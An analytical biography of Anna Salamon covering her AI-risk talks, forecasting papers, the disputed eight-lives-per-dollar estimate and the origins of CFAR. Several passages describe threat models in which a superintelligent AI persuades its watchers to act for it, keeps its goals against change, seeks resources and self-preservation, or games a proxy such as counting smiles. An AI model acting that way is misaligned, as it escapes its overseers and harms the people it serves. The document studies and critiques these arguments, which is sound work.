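# Anna Salamon: AI Risk Work at the Singularity Institute and the Founding of the Center for Applied Rationality

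## How Salamon came to the Singularity Institute, and the argument it was making (2008–2009)

Anna Salamon has worked since 2008 on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on teaching people to reason more accurately. Salamon was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. In 2012 Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR's *Staff* page lists Salamon as president, co-founder and chair of the board. Salamon had earlier done machine learning research for NASA, worked on the statistics of phage metagenomics (the bulk sequencing of viruses that infect bacteria), earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and in Great Books, and entered a graduate programme in philosophy,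 leaving it in 2008.

Salamon traces the change of course to a decision about where to donate a thousand dollars. The account comes from Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind* (2012), a radio interview with the Stanford philosophers John Perry and Ken Taylor that first aired on December 30, 2012, some four years after the event. Salamon was living on a graduate student's income and wanted the money to save as many lives as possible. In the transcript, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, Salamon describes searching for figures on lives saved per dollar and expecting the answer to be aid to Africa. Comparing charity with technology changed that answer. Salamon reasoned that charity has done a good deal but technology has done far more, since it is why people today are rich compared with people two hundred years ago. If technology has that much power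 to help, Salamon thought, a future technology might also topple the things people depend on. Salamon set out to give the money to work on long-term risks from future intelligence, decided that the problem was bigger than expected, and ended up making a career of it.

The reasoning Salamon gave on the radio has a gap, because technology can matter more than charity even if a thousand dollars does nothing to change where technology goes. Closing the gap requires an estimate of how much each dollar shifts the odds, and Salamon offered one in 2009. Such estimates rest on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gift with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so by this measure it is better than a gift certain to save ten, even though the riskier gift will almost certainly save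 nobody. The method gives great weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, because the stakes are so large that even a small change in probability greatly changes the expected value.

### The Institute and its Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear that machines much smarter than people could endanger them, and the organisation turned to that problem. "Singularity" is the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's metaphor for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, beyond which the future is as hard to see into as a black hole. The Institute's publicity was bland about this work; the press release for its 2009 conference, *The Singularity Summit. Thinking About Thinking* (2009), refers to studying the benefits and risks of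 advanced technologies. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, more closely described the staff's work as figuring out how to create very intelligent AI that is friendly to human beings.

The Institute was small. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011 and noted that it had four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 (Salamon) to $80,000 (Yudkowsky), and spent around $500,000 a year. Its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the Institute's tax filings, found that 2008 was the only year from 2002 to 2009 in which it spent more than it took in. In 2009 the Institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. It also relied on a few rich supporters. In 2007 three people, including the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, gave a total of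 $323,000.

Most outsiders came to know the Institute through the Singularity Summit, which it had held every year since 2006. The first Summits were free. According to the announcement of the third, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), they had succeeded with the media but not with donors, so the Institute began to charge. The fourth, on October 3 and 4, 2009, was the first on the East Coast, at the 92nd Street Y in New York. A weekend ticket cost $498. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, put attendance at more than 800, and Bailey put it at about 900. Salamon, whom the host introduced as one of the newest members of the research staff, gave the opening and closing talks.

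### "Shaping the intelligence explosion"

The opening talk took its title from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) defines an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which AI of roughly human ability leads, fairly rapidly, to AI far more capable than all of humanity. Feedback drives the process, because AI designs better AI, which is then better at designing AI.

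In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon made four claims about this process: that intelligence can radically transform the world; that an intelligence explosion may be sudden; that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone and destroy nearly everything people care about; and that a controlled one could save what they care about. The surviving transcript has garbled words and broken sentences, but a summary the blogger David Wood (2009) posted the same afternoon, also titled *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, has the same four claims in the same order and most of the same examples.

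Before arguing for any of these claims, Salamon conceded that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, who would build it, what precautions they would take or what design they would use. The category "minds that are not human" is about as informative as "animals that are not starfish". Salamon instead looked for features that would appear in almost any version of events. If the history of life were rerun, the animals would differ, but eyes, energy storage and digital codes such as DNA and writing would probably appear again. The talk aimed for conclusions of that kind, and Salamon set aside Moore's law, the trend of steadily cheaper computing on which other speakers at the Summit based their forecasts. Wood also noted that the claims do not depend on details of technology, though this is truer of some claims than others.

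The claim that intelligence can transform the world rests on the most general argument. Salamon compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever: an agent with little physical power can still bring about large changes by applying that power cleverly. The world is almost never arranged in the best possible way for a given goal, and a smarter agent will see more of the better arrangements and more ways to reach them. On the radio, Salamon made the same point using Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "cross-domain optimization power", the ability to rearrange the world to suit one's goals in many different fields. The chess computer Deep Blue had that power only within chess, while a five-year-old who can fetch milk from the refrigerator has some of it in general. The definition does not mention consciousness, and Salamon said it did not need to, because the question was what would shape the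 world.

Salamon argued in the talk that intelligence could exceed the human level. A goldfish at the opera misses everything, and she saw no reason to think that human minds miss nothing. As an upper limit she offered AIXI, a mathematical ideal due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every pattern that a computer program could produce, keeps those that fit the data so far, and predicts from all of them together. It could work out the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium, but no real machine could run it. She also gave more down-to-earth evidence from biology. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error and stopped improving it noticeably once culture took over, so humans probably sit near the bottom of the range of general intelligence. This is a decent argument that greater intelligence is possible, though it doesn't show how hard it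 would be to achieve.

Salamon also had to explain how a program confined to a computer could affect the physical world. She argued that just as people with weak muscles build cranes, an AI that controls only the pixels on a screen could persuade whoever is watching to act for it, and go on to build tools of its own. Beyond the lever argument, this step assumes that people are easy to manipulate and that the builders let the machine talk to them.

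The claim that the change would be sudden was the first part of the argument to depend on how AI is made. Part of the case was historical: evolution works over millions of years and culture over thousands of years or even months, so another change of pace would have a precedent. The rest concerned properties of software. A person takes twenty years and much labour to raise, with unpredictable results. The first digital mind would be hard to build too, but the second and third would be copies. The number of possible copies would depend on the price of hardware. If the first mind needed a million dollars of computing a day, there would be few; if it ran on an ordinary computer, there could be billions, and they could earn money or do AI research. Digital minds would also be easy to edit. Researchers could try thousands of small changes, keep the variants that did best at mathematics or paid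 work, and copy them across all the available machines. Each round would take minutes, whereas evolution takes generations.

Nearly any AI that runs on a computer can be copied, so that part of the argument is fairly safe. But the argument also assumes that hardware is cheap, as Salamon's own example shows, and that a few minutes are enough to tell whether a change to a mind is an improvement. Better arithmetic shows up at once, but better scientific ability may take months of research to detect, and the self-improvement loop then runs only as fast as the experiments. Salamon said only that an intelligence explosion *may* be sudden, and the evidence in the talk supports that claim.

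Salamon worded the third claim more strongly, saying that an uncontrolled explosion *would* kill us. She argued that powerful agents rearrange their surroundings to suit their goals. Most goals would be better served by some other arrangement of the matter in human bodies and in the air and land they need, and most ways of rearranging a human being are fatal. She also addressed the usual hopes. One was that an AI would keep people as trading partners, but it could probably build better partners from the same matter, much as the owner of an old Apple II finds a better use for the desk space. Another was that it would ignore people as people ignore ants, but humans have left less and less of nature alone as they have learned more uses for it. A third was that it would treasure human culture, but it could instead scrap and redesign that culture like bad code. What a creature values depends on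 how it is built, as the dung beetle's diet shows, and Salamon thought a machine was no more likely to share human values by chance than an alien was to speak a human language.

The argument depends on where the machine's goals come from. If they are effectively drawn at random from all possible goals, and the machine pursues them without limit, the conclusion is hard to avoid. But builders do not choose goals at random. Perry made roughly this point in the interview, saying that designers supply the goal and should simply make sure it is ours. Salamon agreed with the aim but said that building a superintelligence with human goals is a much harder technical problem than building one with any goals at all, like wanting the first bomb ever exploded to go off in the shape of an elephant. The second kind might therefore come first, she argued, though nobody wants it.

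Taylor suggested another way to avoid the problem, which was to build only tools and never a machine that sets its own ends. Salamon replied that there is no clear line between the two. Evolution "designed" humans to spread their genes and gave them a taste for sweet things as a means to that end, but humans used their intelligence to invent artificial flavours and birth control. I think this is a good reply to the claim that a tool stays a tool by definition.

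 It does less against a cautious builder who keeps a machine's tasks narrow, and Taylor did not press that version.

Salamon argued that nobody could steer an intelligence explosion once it had begun. Reason reported that she compared trying to do so to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. In her view, people could only choose beforehand which kind of explosion to set off. However varied possible minds might be, researchers would need to design only one whose behaviour they could predict and which reliably wanted what they wanted, just as an engineer can design a bridge that stands without predicting every possible bridge. Salamon distinguished this from caging a hostile machine. A machine with the right goals would also try to keep them, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill.

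Getting the goals slightly wrong could be as bad as getting them very wrong, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Some listeners feared a pleasant but unchanging future. Salamon answered that a machine that served their values would not produce such a future if they would regret it. The starting points she suggested in the talk included moral psychology, to find out what people value, and theoretical computer science, to make a machine's behaviour predictable.

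Of the four claims, this one depends most on a particular picture of how AI is built, in which designers write a goal into the system and can check that the goal will hold before they switch it on. It also depends on the claim about suddenness. Salamon said that the builders must get it right the first time, which is true if the change is too fast for corrections. In a slower process, they could learn from their failures.

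When Perry asked on the radio for the odds of avoiding disaster, Salamon gave 40%, calling it "a made-up number with thought behind it". Many colleagues thought that was absurdly optimistic. The main reason for hope was that the world did not need to agree on anything, because it would be enough for the first superintelligence to be good. Taylor objected that nuclear weapons had arrived in the middle of a war and that AI would arrive in similarly chaotic conditions. Salamon answered that AI was probably not close, which left time to think, and that nobody would benefit from a machine that kills everyone. But as Taylor pointed out, people in a race act on what they believe, and a team that doubts the danger has no reason to slow down.

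### How the talk went over

The science blogger Razib Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called the talk a qualitative analysis and, having talked with Salamon before, found it "not too surprising". In his summary, general AI would come fast if it came at all, which is stronger than Salamon's "may". He mainly complained that the talk was hurried at the end, which covered control and was where the argument most needed detail. A sceptical blogger for The New Atlantis found it a fairly standard speech on promise and peril, but thought it raised "an admittedly important question". Stuart Fox, in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), took away that AI smarter than humans was inevitable, and that giving it human goals would take more care than nuclear weapons do.

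Even in that hall, the danger was a minority concern. When Thiel asked the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most, Bailey estimated from the raised hands that about 5% chose killer robots and 30% chose a singularity that takes too long to arrive. Outside the hall, many computer scientists did not think about the matter. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that AI comparable to humans was "really hard" and that no colleague had ever mentioned the Singularity. His objection was about timing, while Salamon had argued only about what would follow if such AI were built. But timing would also matter to a listener deciding where to donate a thousand dollars.

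Karnofsky raised a different doubt in 2011. He accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and had seen few decisive rebuttals of the Institute's arguments, but he saw little sign that its team could do anything about the risk. He asked for achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff told him they were already trying to publish in academic journals, and that Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, had the job of getting the group's ideas into academia.

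## Papers on AI forecasting and the estimate of lives saved per dollar (2009–2014)

By the time Karnofsky asked for publications, Salamon had co-written two short papers on forecasting for the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. In them, she and several co-authors looked for better ways to guess at what the opening talk in New York had left open, such as when human-level AI would arrive.

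### The Uncertain Future

In July 2009, three months before the Summit, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, by Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that turned a person's beliefs about several separate questions into a forecast for AI. Two of the five authors were visiting fellows, volunteers whom the Institute housed while they worked on its projects.

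The group was unhappy with how people wrote about AI's future. The best-known futurists each described a single future in detail, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave ranges of dates for AI without saying how probable they were. Psychologists had found that even experts put too much trust in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Extending a trend line can also mislead, because the conditions that produced the trend may change.

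The application asked how long Moore's law would continue, how much computation it would take to model the brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other disaster was to set society back. Users answered each question by pointing and clicking to draw a probability distribution, so even someone with a favourite answer had to show how likely the others were. The program then fed these distributions into a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and every variable has a probability for each state of its causes. In the continuous-time kind, a variable can change at any moment, so a war might come early and delay everything after it, or come too late to matter. The designers fixed the diagram and users supplied the numbers, which the program used to calculate the probabilities of many possible futures.

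The result could surprise the user who had entered the numbers. If a user's expected future depends on four predictions, and the user gives each an independent 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all four come true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. By the user's own figures, that future probably won't happen. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users, the expected storyline had less than half of the total probability.

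Each entry box had a list of experts' views beside it, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could borrow a figure and concentrate on the questions they did know about. Two people who disagreed about AI could also compare their entries to find which one caused the disagreement. This may have been the most useful part of the design, since it works even if the final forecast is poor. The forecast could easily be poor, because users could change the numbers but not the arrows, and so could not add a cause of AI progress that the designers had left out. The group called the application an early trial with many simplifications, and hoped to build a platform to which other people could add variables.

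### Whether intelligence is simple

In the second paper, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár proposed that many disputes over AI forecasts depend mainly on whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought they might. He joked that human-level AI could require 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, by contrast, had likened the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of separate tools that evolution added one at a time.

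If the principles of intelligence are simple, somebody may find them in one conceptual breakthrough, and human-level AI would then arrive with little warning. Neuroscientists would understand why the brain works, and could build machines that work the same way, before they could copy a whole brain into software. A superhuman AI would be much better than people at designing better algorithms, so growth beyond the human level might be sudden. But simple principles might also let people understand a powerful design well enough to show in advance that it was safe.

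If intelligence is a collection of tricks, progress should be gradual. Builders would copy useful tricks from the brain and rely on black boxes, systems that work without anyone knowing why. The result would be too complicated for anyone to write proofs about it or control it in advance.

This pairing is awkward for the Institute because the sudden intelligence explosion it feared is most likely in the same scenario where its preferred remedy, a design that people can show to be safe, is most likely to work. In the other scenario, people have more time to react but little hope of proving that a design is safe.

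Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence, some of it mathematical, leaned weakly towards simplicity. Given unlimited data and computing power, a program of under 100 lines can learn to predict any data source as well as any other computable predictor, though a method that works on real computers might have to be longer. A theorem also shows that no learner beats the others in every possible world, so general intelligence can exist only if the world has regularities that many tasks share.

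Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution can make animals somewhat smarter by adding more of the same. That would be hard if intelligence were a list of special tricks, like the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half produces the numbers in the second. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, so it cannot be very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

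Other evidence was mixed. People are very good at seeing and finding their way around but poor at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if the mind reuses old special-purpose abilities for new tasks. Human culture has gained from general methods such as science and from specific ones such as potato farming. AI had advanced through general tools for reasoning with probabilities and through special-purpose inventions such as Google's method for ranking web pages. The authors called the evidence "extremely preliminary".

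Today's leading AI systems fit neither view. Developers build them by training large neural networks, and the training procedure is short and general enough to work on text, images and much else. This favours the view that intelligence is simple. But training produces a network with billions of numerical settings that no person chose, and researchers can explain only parts of how it works. Much of the progress has also come from adding hardware and data, and the paper lists this kind of progress as a sign of low intelligibility.

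The paper treats a simple theory of intelligence as good news for safety, but later events have contradicted this. A simple method can produce an opaque intelligence, and the hope of provable safety depended on understanding the intelligence produced. The paper should have treated whether the method is simple and whether people can understand what it produces as separate questions.

### Goertzel's objection and the 2012 chapter

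Neither paper made the case that uncontrolled AI would probably destroy humanity. In October 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained about this gap in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He accepted that advanced AI carried risks, possibly existential ones. The "Scary Idea" was the much stronger claim that AI without a provably friendly design would very likely end in catastrophe. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for that claim, and he offered to correct the post if anyone sent him a link to one.

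Goertzel then built the argument himself. In his version, if somebody made an advanced AI whose design was not provably friendly, it would probably improve itself very fast and become a superhuman mind drawn from the vast majority of possible minds. Human values are complex and fragile, and most of those minds would not fit them well enough to keep people alive and happy. He said that this made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

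The complaint about the missing text was fair. Salamon had presented the argument a year earlier, but a short talk is a poor substitute for a paper that critics can check line by line. The reconstruction is similar to the talk and has the same weak point, which is that it relies on the idea of a mind drawn at random.

In 2012, Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, published a written version as a chapter of the academic volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" argues that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. It also argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits.

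For the first step, Muehlhauser and Salamon weighed things that could speed up AI, such as cheaper hardware and better algorithms, against things that could slow it down, such as a social collapse or a shortage of easy discoveries. The second step relies on the advantages of digital minds that Salamon had listed in the talk. The third step applies to most goals an AI might have, because staying in operation and acquiring resources will usually help achieve them, and pursuing these aims can bring the AI into conflict with people. Human values are also hard to write down precisely, so builders with good intentions could still give a machine the wrong goal.

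The chapter answers the charge that no written argument existed, and it improves on the version Goertzel attacked, partly by concluding less. Its "could destroy" is weaker than the "would kill us" of the 2009 talk and the "probably" in the Scary Idea. The chapter gives reasons to think a fast takeoff is possible, but it doesn't measure how fast an AI could improve itself or show that only a provably safe design would be enough.

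### Eight lives per dollar

Even if the risk is real, answering Salamon's original question of what to do with a thousand dollars requires a numerical estimate. She offered one in the talk that closed the 2009 Summit, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation".

Most of the talk was about why people should do such calculations. According to a New Atlantis blogger's live report, Salamon argued that people act more from habit and roles than from goals. A student may spend four years at medical school because being a doctor seems important, without comparing what different careers pay. She advised writing estimates down and using them to choose. The blogger found this introduction strangely long and asked whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism.

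Salamon put the risk from AI at 7%, which the blogger took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending, and the number of people affected at about 7 billion. After going quickly through several more steps, which the blogger did not record, she estimated that each half day of work would save "something like 800 lives", as would each $100 of funding. That is eight lives per dollar, or about 12 cents a life. At these rates, half a day's work is worth $100, and a year of 250 working days is worth about $50,000.

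The size of the missing step can be inferred from the recorded figures. Seven per cent of 7 billion is 490 million expected deaths. If each dollar prevents eight of them, and later dollars do as much good as the first, about $61 million would remove the risk completely. The calculation therefore presumably assumed that a dollar of work removes about one part in 61 million of the risk. This inference works backwards from the answer, and it fails if the 7% meant something else or if Salamon made other adjustments. But the calculation needs some assumption of this kind, and the result depends on it far more than on the number of people alive, which is easy to look up.

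Saving an average of eight lives per dollar, out of 7 billion, is equivalent to each dollar having about a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everybody. The Institute was spending around $500,000 a year when Karnofsky interviewed its staff. If the rate applied to the Institute, doubling that budget for one year would have bought about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting human extinction. This again assumes that the last dollar does as much as the first.

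Put that way, the number looks less outlandish. One reader who did the calculation in 2011 said it was not obviously crazy, though higher than an organisation should get just for claiming to work on extinction. But 1 in 200,000 would not look obviously crazy either, and nothing in the reported figures supports one number over the other.

Salamon warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, since it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and said they should redo it more carefully if the stakes might be high. Salamon also said, after discussing the estimate with many people, that "the bargain seems robust." A slower takeoff might make the figure ten times lower, Salamon said, but a little money or time would still do an extraordinary amount of good. This test changes only one assumption, and if three of the inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the product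 could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The talk ended with an appeal to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

### Whether to believe the number

Critics complained that Salamon had made up the inputs and multiplied them to get a convenient answer. Defenders replied that people who decline to estimate still have to spend their money on something, and that a disaster may come before rigorous data is available. These are good reasons to make estimates, but they don't show that this particular result is reliable.

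Karnofsky explained a more general worry in 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He took the risks of AI seriously, as he would again in 2011, but compared giving to the Institute with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an unimaginably large reward in return for your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, paying still seems to have positive expected value. Karnofsky objected to paying when he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. If he trusted the figures, he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths.

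The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that people reasonably accept long odds when they vote. In some American states, a single vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Beckstead also argued that people can often be confident that a probability exceeds some minimum even when they cannot name an exact figure. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk of extinction by at least one in a billion. Salamon estimated about the same reduction from a single dollar. The two estimates are compatible because Beckstead's was a minimum, but his claim was far smaller, even though he was sympathetic. Karnofsky answered that he was not comfortable setting any minimum for the Institute's chance of success.

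In 2011 Karnofsky turned this into a statistical argument that donors should treat an estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what they believed about charities before seeing the estimate. He based his models on calculations by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of a charity that plans to invent "metawidgets". A donor thinks there is a 49.99% chance that a donation is worth nothing, a 50% chance that it is worth 1 unit and a 0.01% chance that it is worth 100. The donor then sees an analysis that gives the correct value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, and its result is 100. That result is four times as likely if the true value is 100 (two in three) as if it is not (one in six).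 The chance that the donation is worth 100 therefore rises from 0.01% to about 0.04%, and its expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54 units.

This result depends heavily on the 0.01%. If the donor had started with a 1% chance of the extreme value, the same analysis would have raised the expected value to about 4.4, nearly all of it from the extreme case. The main point of the reply to Karnofsky is that his models work against existential risk charities only because they all but rule out huge returns from the start. In one of his illustrations, the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the average charity, and his bell-shaped prior makes a value that high about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Salamon's colleague Carl Shulman noted that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, which would also have been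 nearly impossible under a bell-shaped prior. Using such a prior also risks double counting if the person making an estimate has already lowered it for seeming too good to be true.

The essay then applies a simpler test, which assumes that Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless. International aid saves a life for about $1,000, and AI risk research would save one for about 10 cents by her estimate. Aid is therefore the better choice for people now alive only if her estimate has less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Karnofsky answered such criticisms by saying that every model simplifies and that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He added that many rough calculations in the past had predicted enormous value, but few of those predictions had come true.

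The reply is right about bell curves, but its own test is too generous because it assumes the work will either succeed or do nothing, and never do harm. Ian Turner, a reader of GiveWell's blog, had asked what would happen if a charity that set out to prevent extinction ended up causing it. If harm is possible, a 1 in 10,000 chance of great success is no longer enough to decide the question, and the donor must again judge whether the people doing the work know what they are doing. The essay also concedes that it needs to explain why other donors haven't already funded work that saves lives so cheaply. It suggests as reasons that experts disagree about AI risk and that the subject sounds absurd, but admits that both facts are also some evidence against the danger.

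People also disagreed about what the figure measured. In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel listed it as eight lives per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A defender called this a misquotation, because the estimate concerned making advanced AI turn out well and the Institute studied only one way of doing that. Critics pointed out that the rate per $100 of funding was on a slide and was plainly meant to be noticed. The slide's wording supports the defender's reading, since the sentence does not name the Institute. But Salamon then asked for donations to the Institute, and at least one reader during its 2011 fund drive concluded that, if the figure was true, the Institute was the place to donate.

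The figure came up again in 2014, after Steinhardt's *Another critique of effective altruism* accused the movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, of making over-confident claims based on too little research. One example from another cause was the philosopher Peter Singer's 2009 claim that $200 could save a life, which turned out to be far too low. In the discussion that followed, a commenter added Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar. Muehlhauser objected that the commenter had left out the warning not to trust the number, but he also thought the estimate was far less robust than Salamon had said. Salamon agreed, and wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated than it had in 2009 and that the estimated impact of a donation towards AI risk was lower, "though still high". Salamon would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

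## From visiting fellows to the Center for Applied Rationality (2009–2015)

In 2009 Salamon estimated that half a day's work on AI risk was worth about as much as a $100 donation, and the Singularity Institute was short of workers as well as money. That spring Salamon had posted a call for summer volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI built around a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Salamon did the first screening of applicants, who had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. The Institute had no fixed plan for the volunteers and wanted to see who would apply, but its list of possible projects already included making and testing lessons in rationality.

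### The visiting fellows

Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara. In December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited others to come at any time of year, for between a week and three months. The Institute paid for room, board and, where needed, airfare, but gave no stipend. Besides the three basic requirements, Salamon listed about a dozen useful extras, including management experience, brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, a legal background, and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help someone notice what the group was missing. Salamon had found that some capable people never applied because they doubted they were good enough, and wrote that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it."

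Salamon still handled applications for the summer of 2010. A colleague who posted as Jasen later took over, and by early 2011 he was choosing participants for the program's successor.

Fellows worked on the foundations of decision theory, a plan for a popular book, the LessWrong wiki, and the forecasting application and conference papers from those years. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks there during a summer holiday, working partly on the Singularity Summit website. Another fellow, who stayed a month and called the Institute a "startup think-tank," taught someone to program in C, helped with a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread other people's work, and prepared for the Summit.

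This fellow also drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. The law comes from economics and holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control something. For example, a central bank may notice that unemployment moves with inflation, then find that the link disappears as soon as it manipulates inflation to create jobs. The fellow argued that AI systems face a similar problem, which gets worse as they grow more powerful. Suppose a machine is designed to make people happy by maximising the number of smiles it detects. A weak machine might tell jokes, while a strong one could find ways to produce smiles that have nothing to do with happiness. This is one way that slightly wrong goals could turn out as badly as very wrong ones, as Salamon had claimed in New York.

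Some readers of the December call doubted the Institute's approach to recruiting. One asked why it recruited from a "predominantly amateur talent pool" instead of Google, Intel, IBM or the Pentagon's research agency. Yudkowsky answered that existing projects to build general AI were not working on how to make it safe, which he considered an entirely different problem. But a shortage of experts on safe AI doesn't show that amateurs would learn the subject faster than professional researchers. Another reader thought that good technical papers would attract rare talent better than popular writing on rationality, and pointed out that most donors could not evaluate the Institute's technical work and had little besides its status to judge it by.

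The terms of the program also limited who could take part. One reader said that a month without pay would be hard to manage, and the same must have been true of many people with careers and families. A program that pays only for food, a bed and a flight will mostly attract students and people between jobs.

### "Humans are not automatically strategic"

Training these newcomers led Salamon to want to develop exercises for teaching rationality for their own sake. In an email quoted in Vice's *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers* (2016), Salamon recalled that preparing people to work at the Institute "required a lot of rationality training". Salamon used "rationality" to mean the ability to form accurate beliefs in confusing situations and to achieve one's goals.

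Salamon had given part of the reason in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a reply to a LessWrong user who wondered why so many clever people spend their time on things that barely help them. The user's example was an aspiring comedian who prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon compared such people to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, which explains the child's failure without assuming a fear of success. Similarly, most courses of action do little for a given goal, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work.

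Salamon wrote that people have goals in a weak sense. They tell stories about what they are aiming for, choose activities that fit those stories, and feel glad or disappointed at the result. But they don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they would know if they had achieved it. They also don't automatically find out how others managed it, test several methods, put most of their effort into the best one, check that they really want the goal, or arrange their surroundings to keep themselves motivated. Her examples included people who train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor.

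Knowing better is not enough, because the part of the mind that reasons in words does not control the part that motivates. Salamon could understand that the glass floor of a tall building was safe, or that ice cream was unhealthy, and still feel the same about it. Practice, such as walking across the glass until the fear wears off, might change the feeling, but people don't automatically practise.

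The calculus test explains how someone can fail without secretly wanting to, but it explains less well why people keep failing, since adults, unlike the child, get some feedback. Comedians, for example, hear whether the audience laughs. Salamon also guessed that perhaps 5% of people could see the use of these habits once someone pointed them out, but gave no source for the figure. Salamon ended with the most practical question, whether training works, and asked if any readers had managed it. One commenter complained that most of the popular replies ignored this question and debated how intelligent people are. The commenter wrote that "Talking about biases is fun, working on them is hard," and thought LessWrong was therefore far behind ordinary time-management books at helping anyone improve.

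### The camps of 2011 and 2012

In March 2011 the Institute replaced that summer's fellowships with a training programme. Jasen's announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), outlined ten weeks of training, six days a week, including meditation, drawing lessons, and "Rejection Therapy", in which people practise making requests they know others will refuse. The organisers planned to run experiments to see which exercises worked best. But the camp had only ten places, and comparing two groups of five can reveal only very large differences.

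A reader calculated that the boot camp would take 660 hours if it kept army hours, and advised the Institute to try a week first. The house the Institute had rented for the boot camp came with a free extra week, and Salamon used it for a shorter course from May 28 to June 4. In the announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), she planned eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on existential risk. She taught with Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. The Institute paid for everything but travel, reasoning that reducing existential risk required more effective people who could do the research, fund it or influence others. It received 112 applications for just over 20 places. One would-be applicant asked how to describe the week to parents without making it sound like a cult.

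Participants particularly liked an exercise on the value of information, which is the expected benefit of finding something out before making a decision. Suppose a commuter thinks a new route to work has a one-in-five chance of being five minutes faster than the usual one, and otherwise expects it to be ten minutes slower. The commuter would lose at most ten minutes by trying it once. If it is faster, the commuter saves five minutes on each of about 220 working days, or some 18 hours a year. A one-in-five chance of saving 18 hours is worth more than three and a half hours, so the new route is worth trying even though it will probably be slower that day. The exercise trained people to ask how much is at stake each time, how often the situation arises and how long the benefit lasts.

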